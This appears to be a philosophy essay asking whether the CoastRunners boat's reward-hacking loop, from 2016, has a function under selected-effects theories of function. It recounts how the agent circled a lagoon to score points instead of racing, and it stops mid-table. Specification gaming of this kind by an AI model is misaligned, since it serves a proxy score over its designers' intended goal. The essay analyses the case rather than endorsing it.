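# The looping CoastRunners boat and other early reinforcement-learning exploits: do they have functions under selected-effects theories?

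## The boat that circled instead of racing, and how its behaviour was learned

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. In 2016 researchers at the AI laboratory OpenAI trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and comes to repeat the ones that bring a numerical reward. The trained program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon instead of racing, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by doing so. AI researchers use the terms "exploit", "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for behaviour like this, which earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

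Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a thing a function rather than just effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to selected-effects theories, an influential family of views, a thing's function is the effect for which earlier things of its type were selected. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. The boat's circling has a somewhat similar history, since it persisted through training because it earned points. It is much less clear whether this is the right kind of history to give the circling a function.

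### What OpenAI reported

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published the case on 21 December in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their team had been running experiments on Universe, a platform OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's launch post, *Universe* (2016), describes how the platform lets a program use a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen's pixels and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse.

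Clark and Amodei wrote that most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by advancing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

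The assumption failed because of where the targets were. The trained agent (a program that acts in an environment) steered its boat into an isolated lagoon, where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. It timed its turns so that the boat reached the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

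Clark and Amodei also made a stronger claim, which retellings tend to omit, that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. If that is right, more training on the same score should, if anything, have reinforced the circling. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei similarly called the looping "the correct solution", since it is how a player gets the most points. He added, as the written account does not, that the targets also give the boat turbo, so a boat that keeps hitting them goes faster and faster.

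The published record of this often-cited case is thin. Clark and Amodei did not name the learning algorithm or give the length of training. They also did not report the number of training runs, so nobody outside the project can tell whether circling in the lagoon was the usual outcome or happened only once. They did not identify the human players behind the 20 percent figure or explain whether those players were trying to score points or win the race. The players' aim affects how to read the figure, because someone racing to the finish will pass up points that someone hunting targets would collect. Clark and Amodei described only the finished behaviour, leaving out how the agent behaved halfway through training, which would help most with a question about selection.

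Sources disagree about how a player wins CoastRunners. According to *Teaching AI Systems to Behave* (The New York Times, 2017), for which Amodei demonstrated the agent to a reporter, a boat must both collect more points than its rivals and finish the course. According to a commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a player can win without crossing the line. Clark and Amodei's account does not settle the matter. The disagreement hardly matters for the training, since the agent learned from its score and not from whether it won. But it affects whether the circling was bad play, because the boat was losing under the newspaper's version of the rules and may have been winning under the other.

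### Whose reward it was

The points the boat earned for hitting targets were part of the game itself. Amodei told Wiblin that this was simply how the game worked, and that one could not change it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mistakenly says that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, and the mistake bears on who selected what. Reward shaping means giving some rewards on the way to a goal, so that a system can start learning before it stumbles on the whole solution. The phrase therefore suggests that researchers wanted the boat to finish the race and added a bonus for targets to help it learn, but nothing in OpenAI's account supports this. Krakovna and colleagues are right to warn that shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they have a particular mathematical form, but the boat is a poor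 example of that problem.

OpenAI built a neural network to read the running score that many browser games display on screen, and generally passed that number to the agent as its reward. The boat's points probably reached the agent this way, but this is not documented, since the launch post does not mention CoastRunners by name.

Two groups of people shaped the reward. The game's makers placed the targets and set their value, presumably to make races more fun for human players. The researchers then chose to treat the score as a stand-in for racing well. Neither group intended to produce a boat that circles, and the researchers did not even intend to reward hitting targets as such.

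They did know about the general problem. Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed "avoiding reward hacking" as one of five practical research problems. In January 2017, Amodei showed the boat in a talk, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), on a slide headed "Reward Hacking in the Wild". The phrase is apt because nobody had built the game to demonstrate the problem.

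### How reinforcement learning works

A reinforcement-learning agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In systems like the boat's, the weights of a neural network encode the policy. These weights are adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for a given input. The input is the picture on the screen, and the output is the probability of each key press (steer left, steer right or go straight).

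After each action, the software returns a new picture, a number called the reward, and a signal that shows whether the run is over. One run of the game is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Training uses only the reward. In an invented example, every target is worth 10 points and a boat hits targets 42 times in an episode. Its return is 420 whether it hit 42 different targets on its way round the course or the same three targets on each of fourteen laps of a lagoon.

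A new agent's policy is close to random. In a standard set-up, as OpenAI described it, researchers start agents from scratch "and let them twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", during which the agents come to repeat whatever happened to bring reward. An agent that always took the action its policy favoured couldn't discover a better one, so designers make it keep trying others, which is called exploration. They often do this by having the agent draw its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities.

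The agent learns from these trials because the training program updates its weights slightly after a stretch of play. In one common family of methods, the update makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than usual for that situation, and less probable if they led to less. Other methods estimate how much reward each action is likely to lead to and then favour the action with the highest estimate. In both cases the agent plays the next stretch with a slightly different policy, and so meets slightly different situations.

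An update depends on the rewards that followed an action, whether or not the action caused them. If a boat swerves by chance and then hits a target, the swerve becomes more likely, just as a skilful turn would. The actions of the previous few seconds also become more likely, because the update doesn't separate the actions that helped from those that didn't. The gains for actions that didn't help average out only over many trials. If finishing the race brought no points, it would have had no direct influence on the weights.

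### From an accident to a habit

OpenAI published no record of the boat's progress during training. The account below reconstructs how the boat would ordinarily have gone from random steering to a well-timed circle, based on how these methods generally work.

Early in training, the boat moves erratically near the start. Occasionally it hits a target, the score goes up, and the updates strengthen whatever steering came just before. The boat gets somewhat better at hitting targets. In some episodes it enters the lagoon, by a wrong turn or after bouncing off another boat, and knocks over three targets in a short time. It steers too badly to leave quickly, so it is still there when the targets reappear, and it hits one or two of them again.

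Those episodes end with unusually high returns, so the updates raise the probability of the actions taken in them, including turning into the lagoon and circling there. The next batch of episodes then contains more and longer visits to the lagoon. As this repeats, the agent gets more experience of the lagoon and less of the rest of the course, so its policy improves at circling while its racing stays poor. If the boat seldom gets near the finish line, the agent has little chance of learning what lies beyond it. OpenAI could connect a single agent to hundreds of copies of a game at once, and with that set-up a lucky discovery in one copy would soon change how the boat steered in all of them.

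The boat would learn the fine timing last. Random variation makes some circles a little wider or faster than others. Circles that bring the boat back just as the targets reappear score the most per minute, because a boat that returns early finds no targets and one that returns late loses scoring time. The updates shift the policy towards these circles in small steps. The turbo would shorten each lap and so change which circle is best, and the policy would have to shift again. Nothing in Clark and Amodei's account suggests that the fires and collisions lost the boat points. If they lost it only time, a lap with a crash could still be a good one, and the crashes would have persisted as a by-product of the circling without helping to sustain it.

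Other histories would also fit the published facts. The agent may have raced passably for a while before it found the lagoon, in which case circling replaced an established way of playing instead of developing from random steering. OpenAI sometimes first trained its agents to imitate human players, but Clark and Amodei listed learning from demonstrations among the possible remedies for the boat's behaviour, which suggests that this agent had no such training. In all these versions, circling first occurred for reasons unrelated to the points it earned, then earned more points than the alternatives the agent had tried, and became more frequent for that reason.

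Some evidence suggests that the circling depended on the reward and was not just a quirk of the network or the game's controls. Amodei and a colleague, Paul Christiano, later worked on methods in which a person guides training by judging samples of an agent's behaviour. The New York Times reported that, with a few clicks, the researchers could show the system that it needed to win points while also moving towards the finish line. A different reward would have favoured different behaviour. This evidence is fairly weak, because the newspaper gave no figures for how well the corrected boat raced.

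### Something it does, or something it is for

The example is still in use, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) makes it a classroom exercise. People who describe the boat readily attribute a purpose to it, but they disagree about what that purpose is. Clark returned to the boat in a speech quoted in *Import AI 431 Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), describing it as pursuing "its goal, which was the high score". The reporter for The New York Times thought the boat was too interested in the little green widgets. In the AI Incident Database's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, one classification treats the case as a specification failure, which places the fault with the people who chose the reward, while an automated classifier filed the same incident under AI pursuing its own goals.

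Saying that the boat has a goal suggests that it has a mind, and a simple game-playing network may well not have one. Saying that its behaviour has a function doesn't suggest this, since hearts have functions without wanting anything. Hearts also came to have the function of pumping without anyone intending it, so the absence of any intention that the boat should circle does not by itself show that circling has no function. However, the boat's policy is an artefact, and people usually look to an artefact's makers and users to learn what it is for. The makers of this policy intended the boat to race.

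The boat circles because of what circling achieved, much as a heart is there because it pumps. Selected-effects theories require more than this loose resemblance. They set conditions on the history behind a trait, on whether later instances are copies of earlier ones, and on which effect led to the trait being selected. Neither the people who made the game nor the people who trained the agent wanted the boat to circle. Is scoring points the function of the circling, or only one of its effects?

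## What selected-effects theories require before something has a function

A theory of function must explain how a thing can be there because of what it does, and it must allow a thing to have a function that it fails to perform. Justin Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the zebra to show why the first requirement is hard to meet. According to the leading hypothesis, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. But a zebra grows its stripes before they deter any fly, so an effect of the stripes seems to explain its own cause.

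Selected-effects theorists resolve the puzzle by attributing a living zebra's stripes to an effect that its ancestors' stripes had. Those stripes deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than zebras without stripes, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

A theory of function must also distinguish functions from side effects and malfunctions. A heart's function is to pump, its thumping is a side effect, and cardiac arrest is a malfunction. Listing everything hearts do would not separate these, nor would counting how often they do each, since hearts thump as regularly as they pump. Philosophers call functions "normative" because a thing can fail to perform them. Garson uses the word only in this sense, without implying approval of success, so it can apply to a behaviour nobody wanted, such as the boat's circling.

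### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition with two clauses. The function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so clause (a) excludes thumping. Wright used the oxygen in human blood to show why clause (b) is needed. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries it round the body, so binding satisfies clause (a). But binding fails clause (b), because it is how the oxygen gets into the bloodstream and not a consequence of its being there. Releasing energy in the body's cells satisfies both clauses, so that is the oxygen's function.

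Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, thought the formula's most striking feature was its simplicity. It doesn't refer to minds or genes, so it applies to both organs and tools. It would also make scoring points the function of the CoastRunners boat's circling, since the circling is there because it scores points, and the points are a consequence of the circling.

The formula gives functions to things that plainly have none. Christopher Boorse made this objection in "Wright on Functions" (1976) with the following example. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas, and the hose springs a leak. The scientist notices the leak but breathes in the gas and passes out before fixing it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. The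 leak therefore meets both clauses of the formula, but nobody would say that it is for releasing gas.

Godfrey-Smith adapted a simpler case from Boorse. A small rock in a stream holds up a larger one, and the small rock would wash away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock, but doing so is not its function.

In each case something stays where it is because of one of its effects. However, the leaky hose was not selected over rival hoses, and it does not descend from earlier leaky hoses that disabled earlier scientists. If leaky hoses somehow produced more leaky hoses because their gas kept repairers away, then after many generations it would be much harder to deny that the leaks had a function. This is roughly why later theorists included selection in the definition. Godfrey-Smith credits Ruth Millikan, whose theory is the most detailed of its kind, with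 an answer that combines lines of copied things with an explicit requirement of selection.

Millikan also objected to Wright's use of "because". Wright denied that "because X does Z" was shorthand for "because things like X have done Z in the past". *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) replies that Wright never explained how a truth about what a thing does now could cause it to be there now. Millikan wrote that there was "no overlap at all" between Wright's formula and her theory, though people often treat his formula as an early version of hers. Her claim seems too strong, since both try to explain a thing's presence by its effects. But only Millikan's version makes the explanation an ordinary causal one, in which the causes come first.

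### Millikan's definition

Millikan first set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Its central term is "proper function", where "proper" means a thing's own, as in "property", not correct or respectable. The term applies to words, customs and tools as well as organs.

The definition relies on an account of copying, or "reproduction". B is a reproduction of A if the two share some property and the laws at work in the situation make B's version of it depend on A's. If A's version had been different, within some range, B's would have differed in the same way as a result. A photocopy is a reproduction of the original letter because if the letter had said "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", the photocopy would have said "Tuesday" too. Two photocopies of one letter are not reproductions of each other, however similar they look, because changing one would not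 change the other.

Hearts fail this test. If a surgeon had given a woman an artificial valve before she conceived, her child would still have grown a natural one, so the child's heart is not a copy of hers. Genes pass it, because a change in a parent's gene reappears in the gene the child inherits. Millikan therefore classes genes as a first-order family, whose members are copies of earlier members. She classes hearts as a higher-order family, whose members are alike because they were produced by copied things whose functions include producing them.

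Now take an item *m* that belongs to such a family, and let *C* be the character that its members share through copying. For *m* to have an effect *F* as a direct proper function, three things must be true:

1. Some of *m*'s ancestors did *F*.
2. Having *C* went together with doing *F*, in part because *C* caused *F*, across a set of things that included those ancestors and also things without *C*.
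3. This correlation helps to explain why *m* exists, either because it led directly to *m*'s reproduction or because it explains why the family multiplied.

For a zebra, *C* is having stripes and *F* is deterring flies. Ancestral stripes deterred flies. Striped animals suffered fewer bites than plain ones, partly because of their stripes. That difference helps explain why there are striped zebras now.

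The words "things without *C*" in the second clause make selection a requirement. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains that copying and useful effects are not enough, because that description "also fits each of the stages of any cyclical process". Rain fills lakes, the lakes evaporate and form clouds, and the clouds bring more rain. Each shower helps to cause later showers, but rain has no function in Millikan's sense because it did not outcompete anything. A correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones, so there must have been competitors that lacked the character and did worse as a result.

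Millikan meant the definition to include malformed things too, as long as they come from the right family. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, because it belongs to a line of ears that multiplied partly by enabling hearing.

Millikan's rough summary in the 1989 paper gives two ways a thing can have a function. A thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and it exists because they performed it. A thing that is not a copy can instead get a derived function from whatever produced it.

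### Neander and Godfrey-Smith on natural selection

In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Karen Neander stayed closer to biology. On her account, a trait's proper function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. In her fuller definition, which she offered for physiology, the function of an organism's part is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps.

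Neander was defining functions in physiology, so her definition does not show that functions elsewhere need genes. If it covered every function, the boat's steering habit would have none, because a habit stored in a network's weights has no genotype. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists versions of selected-effects theory that go beyond natural selection and appeal to learning, conditioning and the spread of ideas from person to person.

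Both definitions face a difficulty about timing. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but the flippers that descend from those limbs are not failed wings. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection counts. On this "modern history" theory, a thing has a function *F*, roughly, if it meets three conditions. First, it belongs to a family whose members pass on some property by copying and are parts of larger systems, such as organisms. Second, members of the family exist now partly because earlier members did well under selection in the recent past by adding to the fitness of those systems. Third, selection favoured those earlier members because they did *F* by means of the copied property.

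Under the recency condition, a penguin's flippers have the function of swimming because selection has recently favoured them for it. The condition about larger systems denies functions to stretches of DNA that spread at the expense of the organisms that carry them, since they do not contribute to the fitness of the system they are part of.

Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objected to requiring recent selection because many traits with obvious functions may not have undergone any. Selection needs variation, so if every animal in a population has had the same version of a trait for a long time, there has been nothing to select between. A defender can reply that harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them, so variants of the trait exist even if they never become common. Schwartz's alternative was to let a trait keep its function through periods without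 selection as long as it remains useful. Similarly, a trained network's weights stop changing when training ends, so a theory that requires continuing selection would need to explain whether the network's habits keep any functions they gained.

David Buller went further and questioned whether selection is needed at all. He distinguished a strong version of the historical theory, which requires selection, from a weak version, which he preferred. On the weak version, a heritable trait need only have contributed to its bearers' fitness in the past, whether or not there were competitors that lacked the trait. This avoids Schwartz's problem, but it gives up the contrast with competitors that Millikan used to exclude cycles.

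### The three conditions

Three conditions recur in these definitions, although no single author lists them this way. The history condition is that a thing is present now because earlier things of its type had a certain effect. The reproduction condition is that later things of the type are copies of earlier ones. The contribution condition is that the effect named as the function helped cause the copying and did not merely accompany it.

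| Account | History | Reproduction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Present tense only: the thing is there because of what it does | Not required | The effect must explain why the thing is there |
| Millikan | Ancestors must have had the effect | Required for direct functions | The character must have caused the effect, in contrast with rivals that lacked it |
| Neander | Earlier parts of the same type must have had the effect | Through an inherited genotype | The effect must have caused selection of the genotype |
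| Godfrey-Smith | As for Millikan, but the selection must be recent | Required | The effect must have added to the fitness of a larger system |

Of the three conditions, reproduction is the most contested among people who accept the general approach. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, regards copying as Millikan's central insight, since a copy points back in time to its original. But Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, accepts that things can have functions if they merely outlasted their rivals because of what they did.

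Zebra stripes meet all three conditions, if the hypothesis about flies is right. Small changes to the example show how a trait could fail each one.

For an effect to be a trait's function, it must have helped the trait get copied. Black stripes get hotter than white ones in sunshine, and this uneven heating has accompanied the copying of stripes for as long as there have been striped zebras. If it made no difference to how many foals those zebras raised, it is a side effect, just as thumping is a side effect of the heart. (Some biologists have suggested that stripes help zebras keep cool. If they are right, the heating might be part of a second function.) Millikan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober: selection *of* a trait brings along all its effects, but the trait was selected *for* only those that made a difference.

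A trait could fail only the reproduction condition, as stripes would in a herd of zebras whose coat patterns are not inherited. Accidents in the womb decide whether a foal is striped or plain. Flies then carry disease to the plain animals, and after a few years most of the survivors are striped. The stripes are still there because they deterred flies, but no zebra's stripes are copied from another's, and the next generation will be as mixed as the last. These stripes have no direct proper function on Millikan's theory, though they might have a function on a theory that accepts retention in place of copying.

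A case in which only the history condition fails is harder to construct. Suppose the few zebras that first reached an island without flies happened to be striped, so stripes became universal there. This year flies arrive. The adults inherited their stripes, so the reproduction condition holds. The stripes are helping the adults raise more foals than they otherwise would, so deterring flies is helping to cause copying. But earlier stripes had no flies to deter, so deterring flies does not explain why the adults have stripes. Their stripes are useful but do not yet have the function of deterring flies. Even in the foals, the function would be doubtful on Millikan's theory unless there were some plain zebras for the striped ones to outdo.

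The case is contrived because the history and contribution requirements are closely related. The first is that some past effect explains why the thing is here, and the second is that the effect under discussion is that past effect. The distinction is still useful for the boat, because someone can be sure that past rewards explain the circling but unsure which effect of circling the training favoured.

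A trait can meet the history condition while remaining rare. Garson's example is the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 percent of males look like females. Selection maintains this form at a low frequency, and its features have functions despite being rare. OpenAI has not said how many training runs ended in the lagoon, but this matters less to the question of function than it might seem. If the circling arose in only one run, whether it has a function depends on why it persisted in that run.

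The condition also leaves unclear what past selection explains. Matthen illustrates this problem, which comes from Sober, with tigers. If prey spotted plain tigers more easily and the plain tigers starved, this explains why most tigers are now striped. It arguably doesn't explain why any particular tiger is striped, since that tiger inherited its stripes from its parents and would have had them whatever happened to the plain ones. Sober concluded that selection explains only the make-up of populations. Millikan disagrees, arguing that whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive helps explain why the animal exists, and so why its stripes do. This seems right as far as it goes, because the animal would not exist if its ancestors had died young, but it explains the tiger's existence more directly than its stripes. The problem is harder for a single network in training, since it is less obvious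 what the population would be.

### Why present ability does not matter

Garson notes that on all these historical accounts, a thing's past determines whether it has a function and which function it has, while its present state determines whether it can perform that function. So a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that has never opened a can is still a can opener.

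The main rival to historical theories is Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. This works well for explaining how a system operates, but an item can have a function only if it is capable of performing it. On this account, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to produce rain, yet a cloud that drifts away without raining has not malfunctioned. Millikan thinks the two accounts describe different things that share a name, and she does not think Cummins is wrong.

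A theory based on present abilities could allow for failure by adding the words "in normal conditions", so that a faulty heart counts as defective because typical hearts pump in normal conditions. Millikan argued that the plausible definition of normal conditions refers to history: for mice, they are the conditions in which their dispositions actually helped them to survive. She considered two other definitions using an imaginary mouse called Amos, who is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would make outer space normal for Amos, and his main disposition there would be to explode. If they are the best conditions for Amos, they include a world without cats.

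This argument is strong against averages taken across all circumstances, but a critic could choose a more careful average, such as one over the recent lives of healthy mice. However, "healthy" needs explaining too, and typical performance is a poor guide to function. Mating displays would still have the function of attracting mates even if most displays failed to attract one.

The hardest consequence to accept is that a thing with the right abilities can lack functions because it has no history. Millikan asks the reader to imagine that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of the reader. Its heart beats and its eyes guide it about the room. But nothing copied these parts from earlier ones, and nothing with a function produced them. On Millikan's theory, the double's heart therefore does not have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching has no function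 even when it scratches an itch.

Many people find this absurd and take it as a reason to reject historical theories. The double's heart keeps it alive just as any heart does, and a doctor who examined the double would find nothing unusual. Millikan accepts that people would say the heart had a purpose, but compares them to people who take fool's gold for gold. Her theory is meant to explain what functions are, as the discovery that water is H2O explained what water is, and not to describe how people use the word. In the actual world, complicated and useful mechanisms always have the right history, so complexity and usefulness are excellent evidence of a function, but they aren't what having a function consists in. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), Millikan lists some of the history behind an ordinary person's thought about his wife that the double would lack, including the evolution of a human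 brain and a childhood spent among the kinds of things he learned to think about.

The comparison with gold does not prove the theory, because it assumes that history is to function what atomic structure is to gold, and critics deny this. Not every selected-effects theorist can use the comparison, either. Neander defended conceptual analysis against Millikan, and so had to rely on the concept modern biologists use rather than on what anyone might say about an imaginary double. Millikan's better argument is about failure. If the double's heart had formed with a leaking valve, we would need a reason to call it a defective heart rather than a working example of something else. For ordinary hearts, a historical theorist can point to the hearts that came before. The double's heart has no such predecessors, so there is no standard for it to fall short of. Someone who thinks a leaking valve would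 obviously be a defect even in the double will not be persuaded, but they need another source for the standard.

The first occurrence of a trait in evolution is a less fanciful version of the case. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that it has no selected function unless a mechanism that already had a function produced it. The first striped zebra may have suffered far fewer bites than its neighbours, but its stripes did not yet have the function of deterring flies. This is true whether a theory requires copying or accepts retention, because both require some selection first.

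Suppose a programmer made a double of OpenAI's trained agent by filling a network with random weights that happened to match. The double's boat would turn into the lagoon and hit the same three targets for the same score, but its circling would have no function because it would have no history of earlier circles. The trained agent's first circle had no such history either. The boat may have hit all three targets on that lap, but only by accident, and the lap could at most have begun the history that later circles needed to have a function.

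## The view that trial-and-error learning gives the circling a function

Training made later laps of the lagoon more likely because earlier laps had scored points. Several philosophers think that a history of learning like this can give a behaviour a function, as natural selection gave zebra stripes theirs. If they are right, the function of the boat's circling is to score points.

### Selection within a lifetime

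Psychologists compared learning with natural selection long before anyone trained a program to play video games. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in small puzzle boxes. A cat that pressed a bar or slid a latch got out and received a piece of fish, and over many trials the cats generally escaped faster. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, this persuaded Thorndike that the cats had no sudden insight into the box, and that release and food had automatically strengthened the successful response.

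B. F. Skinner treated trial-and-error learning as a second kind of selection. He argued in *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984; first published in 1981) that natural selection prepares a species only for conditions like those of its past. Operant conditioning, in which the events that follow a response strengthen it, lets an animal acquire behaviour suited to surroundings its ancestors never met.

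Both psychologists thought that a regular connection between a response and its reward was enough for selection, without the animal doing the selecting. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI compared circling with racing and chose circling for the CoastRunners boat. Skinner's description could also cover the boat, since he placed this kind of causation "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". But Skinner was explaining where behaviour comes from. Showing that a learned behaviour also has a function, which it might fail to perform, takes a further argument.

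### Dretske's rat

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something. One thing indicates another if it occurs only when the other does, as smoke indicates fire. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains Dretske's account with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food whenever a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that occurs when it sees the light, but at first this state plays no part in bar pressing. Conditioning then makes the state a cause of bar pressing because the state indicates that the light is on. Dretske concluded that the state had acquired the function of indicating this, and was now a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

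Something similar may have happened in the boat's network. Presumably some pattern of activity came to occur when the boat was nearing a target that was about to reappear, and training linked that pattern to turning the boat. On Dretske's account, the pattern would then have the function of indicating that a target was due. But that function would belong to only one part of the mechanism that produces the circling, so it would not settle what the circling itself is for.

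Stich pointed out that Dretske never analysed the notion of function and relied on readers' intuitive grasp of it. The rat's internal state correlates with the light, but also with a closed switch in the apparatus and with the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich could not tell which of these the state was supposed to indicate. Without a theory of function, the same doubt would arise about any pattern in the boat's network.

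Dretske might also have refused to extend the account to a program. According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence must come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own book mentions learning in neural networks. Dretske's claim also seems mistaken, at least about behaviour, because the people who built the boat's network did not write the steering into it.

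### Garson's parity argument

Garson's generalized selected-effects theory provides the definition of function that Dretske's account lacks. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to be differentially reproduced or differentially retained in a population. A trait is differentially retained when it outlasts its rivals without making copies. Anything that has a function on the traditional theory has the same function on Garson's.

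Garson gives the example of an infant that learns that a piercing cry is more likely than a softer one to bring its father. The father's attention reinforces the disposition to cry piercingly, which becomes stronger than the infant's dispositions to cry in other ways. Garson holds that this is enough to give the cry a new function, even though cries do not reproduce.

Millikan also thinks that trial-and-error learning creates functions, but she treats each performance of a learned behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. Garson finds it more natural to say that a single disposition has lasted while others faded. If his description is better, the cry cannot get a function directly under a theory that requires copying.

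Garson's main argument is that the case for selected-effects theories does not depend on copying. Supporters defend these theories because they distinguish functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait is there, and allow a trait to fail. A theory that requires only retention does all three equally well. Suppose the infant's cry also makes the neighbour's dog bark. The barking did nothing to reinforce the cry, so it is an accident. "Because it brings her father" is a correct causal explanation of why the infant cries like that, since earlier cries did bring him. And if her father is out one evening, the cry still has the function of bringing him, because its history fixes its function, but it fails to perform it.

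Garson concludes that it is arbitrary to restrict functions to things that are copied, because the reasons for accepting the traditional theory apply equally to things that merely persist. He insists that this is an argument from parity of reasoning, not from analogy, so it does not depend on how closely learning resembles evolution. This makes it useful in the boat's case, because neural network training differs from natural selection in many ways, and a critic could use any of them against an analogy.

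The argument applies only to people who accept a selected-effects theory on these grounds. One of Garson's referees suggested that someone might instead hold the traditional theory because biologists who attribute a function to a trait sometimes just mean that it evolved by natural selection. Garson agreed that such a person could consistently reject the generalized theory. But he noted that the leading defenders of selected-effects theories, including Millikan and Neander, argued from explanation or failure, and that philosophers dispute whether biologists use "function" that way.

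### Connections that survive in the brain

Whether the infant's cry involves copying can be disputed, but copying is much harder to find in some changes in the brain. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Most of the relevant neurons in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to either eye, but most of those in the kittens came to respond only to the open eye over the following months.

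Disuse alone could not explain the change, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to either eye. The researchers inferred that connections from the open eye had displaced those from the other. Garson holds that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because this is why they survived.

A defender of copying could try to find reproduction here. Perhaps an early connection brings a neuron the nourishment it needs to form later connections, which would make them offspring of the early one. Garson and Papineau reply in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that if a woman's first child brings her so much joy that she has a second, the first child helped to cause the second, but the second is not a copy of the first.

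Garson and Papineau also describe a simplified case that is closer to a game-playing network. A rat enters a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. In its brain, a neuron that responds to red and a neuron that responds to blue each connect to a neuron that triggers feeding. Eating red things brings food, so the connection from the red neuron survives and the one from the blue neuron disappears. The surviving connection then has the function of causing the rat to feed. If a connection in a brain can acquire a function this way, it is hard to see why a connection in an artificial network could not, provided that training does retain some things over others.

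These functions can be new. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) mentions an area of the brain that helps people read and parts of the temporal lobe that help them play Tetris. Natural selection could not have favoured either ability for its own sake, because writing is too recent and Tetris is far newer. So the boat's habit could still have a function even though it serves only a video game.

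On this view, the circling could have a function even though it defeated OpenAI's purpose. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things such as food and sex, but in a drug user it may also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of those things. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objects that this gives the same thing conflicting standards. Garson accepts the conflict but replies that the traditional theory allows it too, because selection can act on individuals and groups at once. Among water striders, which are insects that live on the surface of ponds, selection between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while selection between groups works against them. By the same reasoning, circling could have the function of scoring points even if the program as a whole was meant for racing.

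Garson requires retention to occur within a population, partly so that hard rocks on a beach do not acquire functions by outlasting soft ones. Whether a single network in training contains the right kind of population is disputable. The other accounts of learning do not require a population.

### Feedback that stabilises a behaviour

As Butlin explains it, Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of mental representation lists several processes that can give a feature a function, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than seeking one formula that covers every function. Each process can "stabilise" a feature, which means making it persist because of its effects, and this gives the feature the function of producing those effects.

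Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that produce outcomes robustly, meaning reliably and in varied circumstances. This is a reason to treat the boat differently from Boorse's leaking hose. The leak persisted because of its effect on the scientist, but it never got better at producing that effect. The boat's timing very probably improved over training, since random steering would not reach the targets just as they reappeared. The agent also kept scoring through fires and collisions, which suggests that it could hit targets from more than one exact position.

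Building on Shea's account, Butlin argues that any process of selection or learning that creates functions requires an entity whose features the process preserves or modifies, an environment, inputs from the environment to the entity, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features persist. Butlin does not discuss CoastRunners, so the right-hand column below is an inference from his account.

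| Element | Natural selection of zebra stripes | Training of the CoastRunners agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entity with features that can persist or change | A population of zebras, some striped and some plain | The neural network, with its weights and steering habits |
| Environment | The zebras' surroundings, including biting flies | The game, including the lagoon, the targets and the other boats |
| Inputs | The conditions that face each new generation | The picture on the screen |
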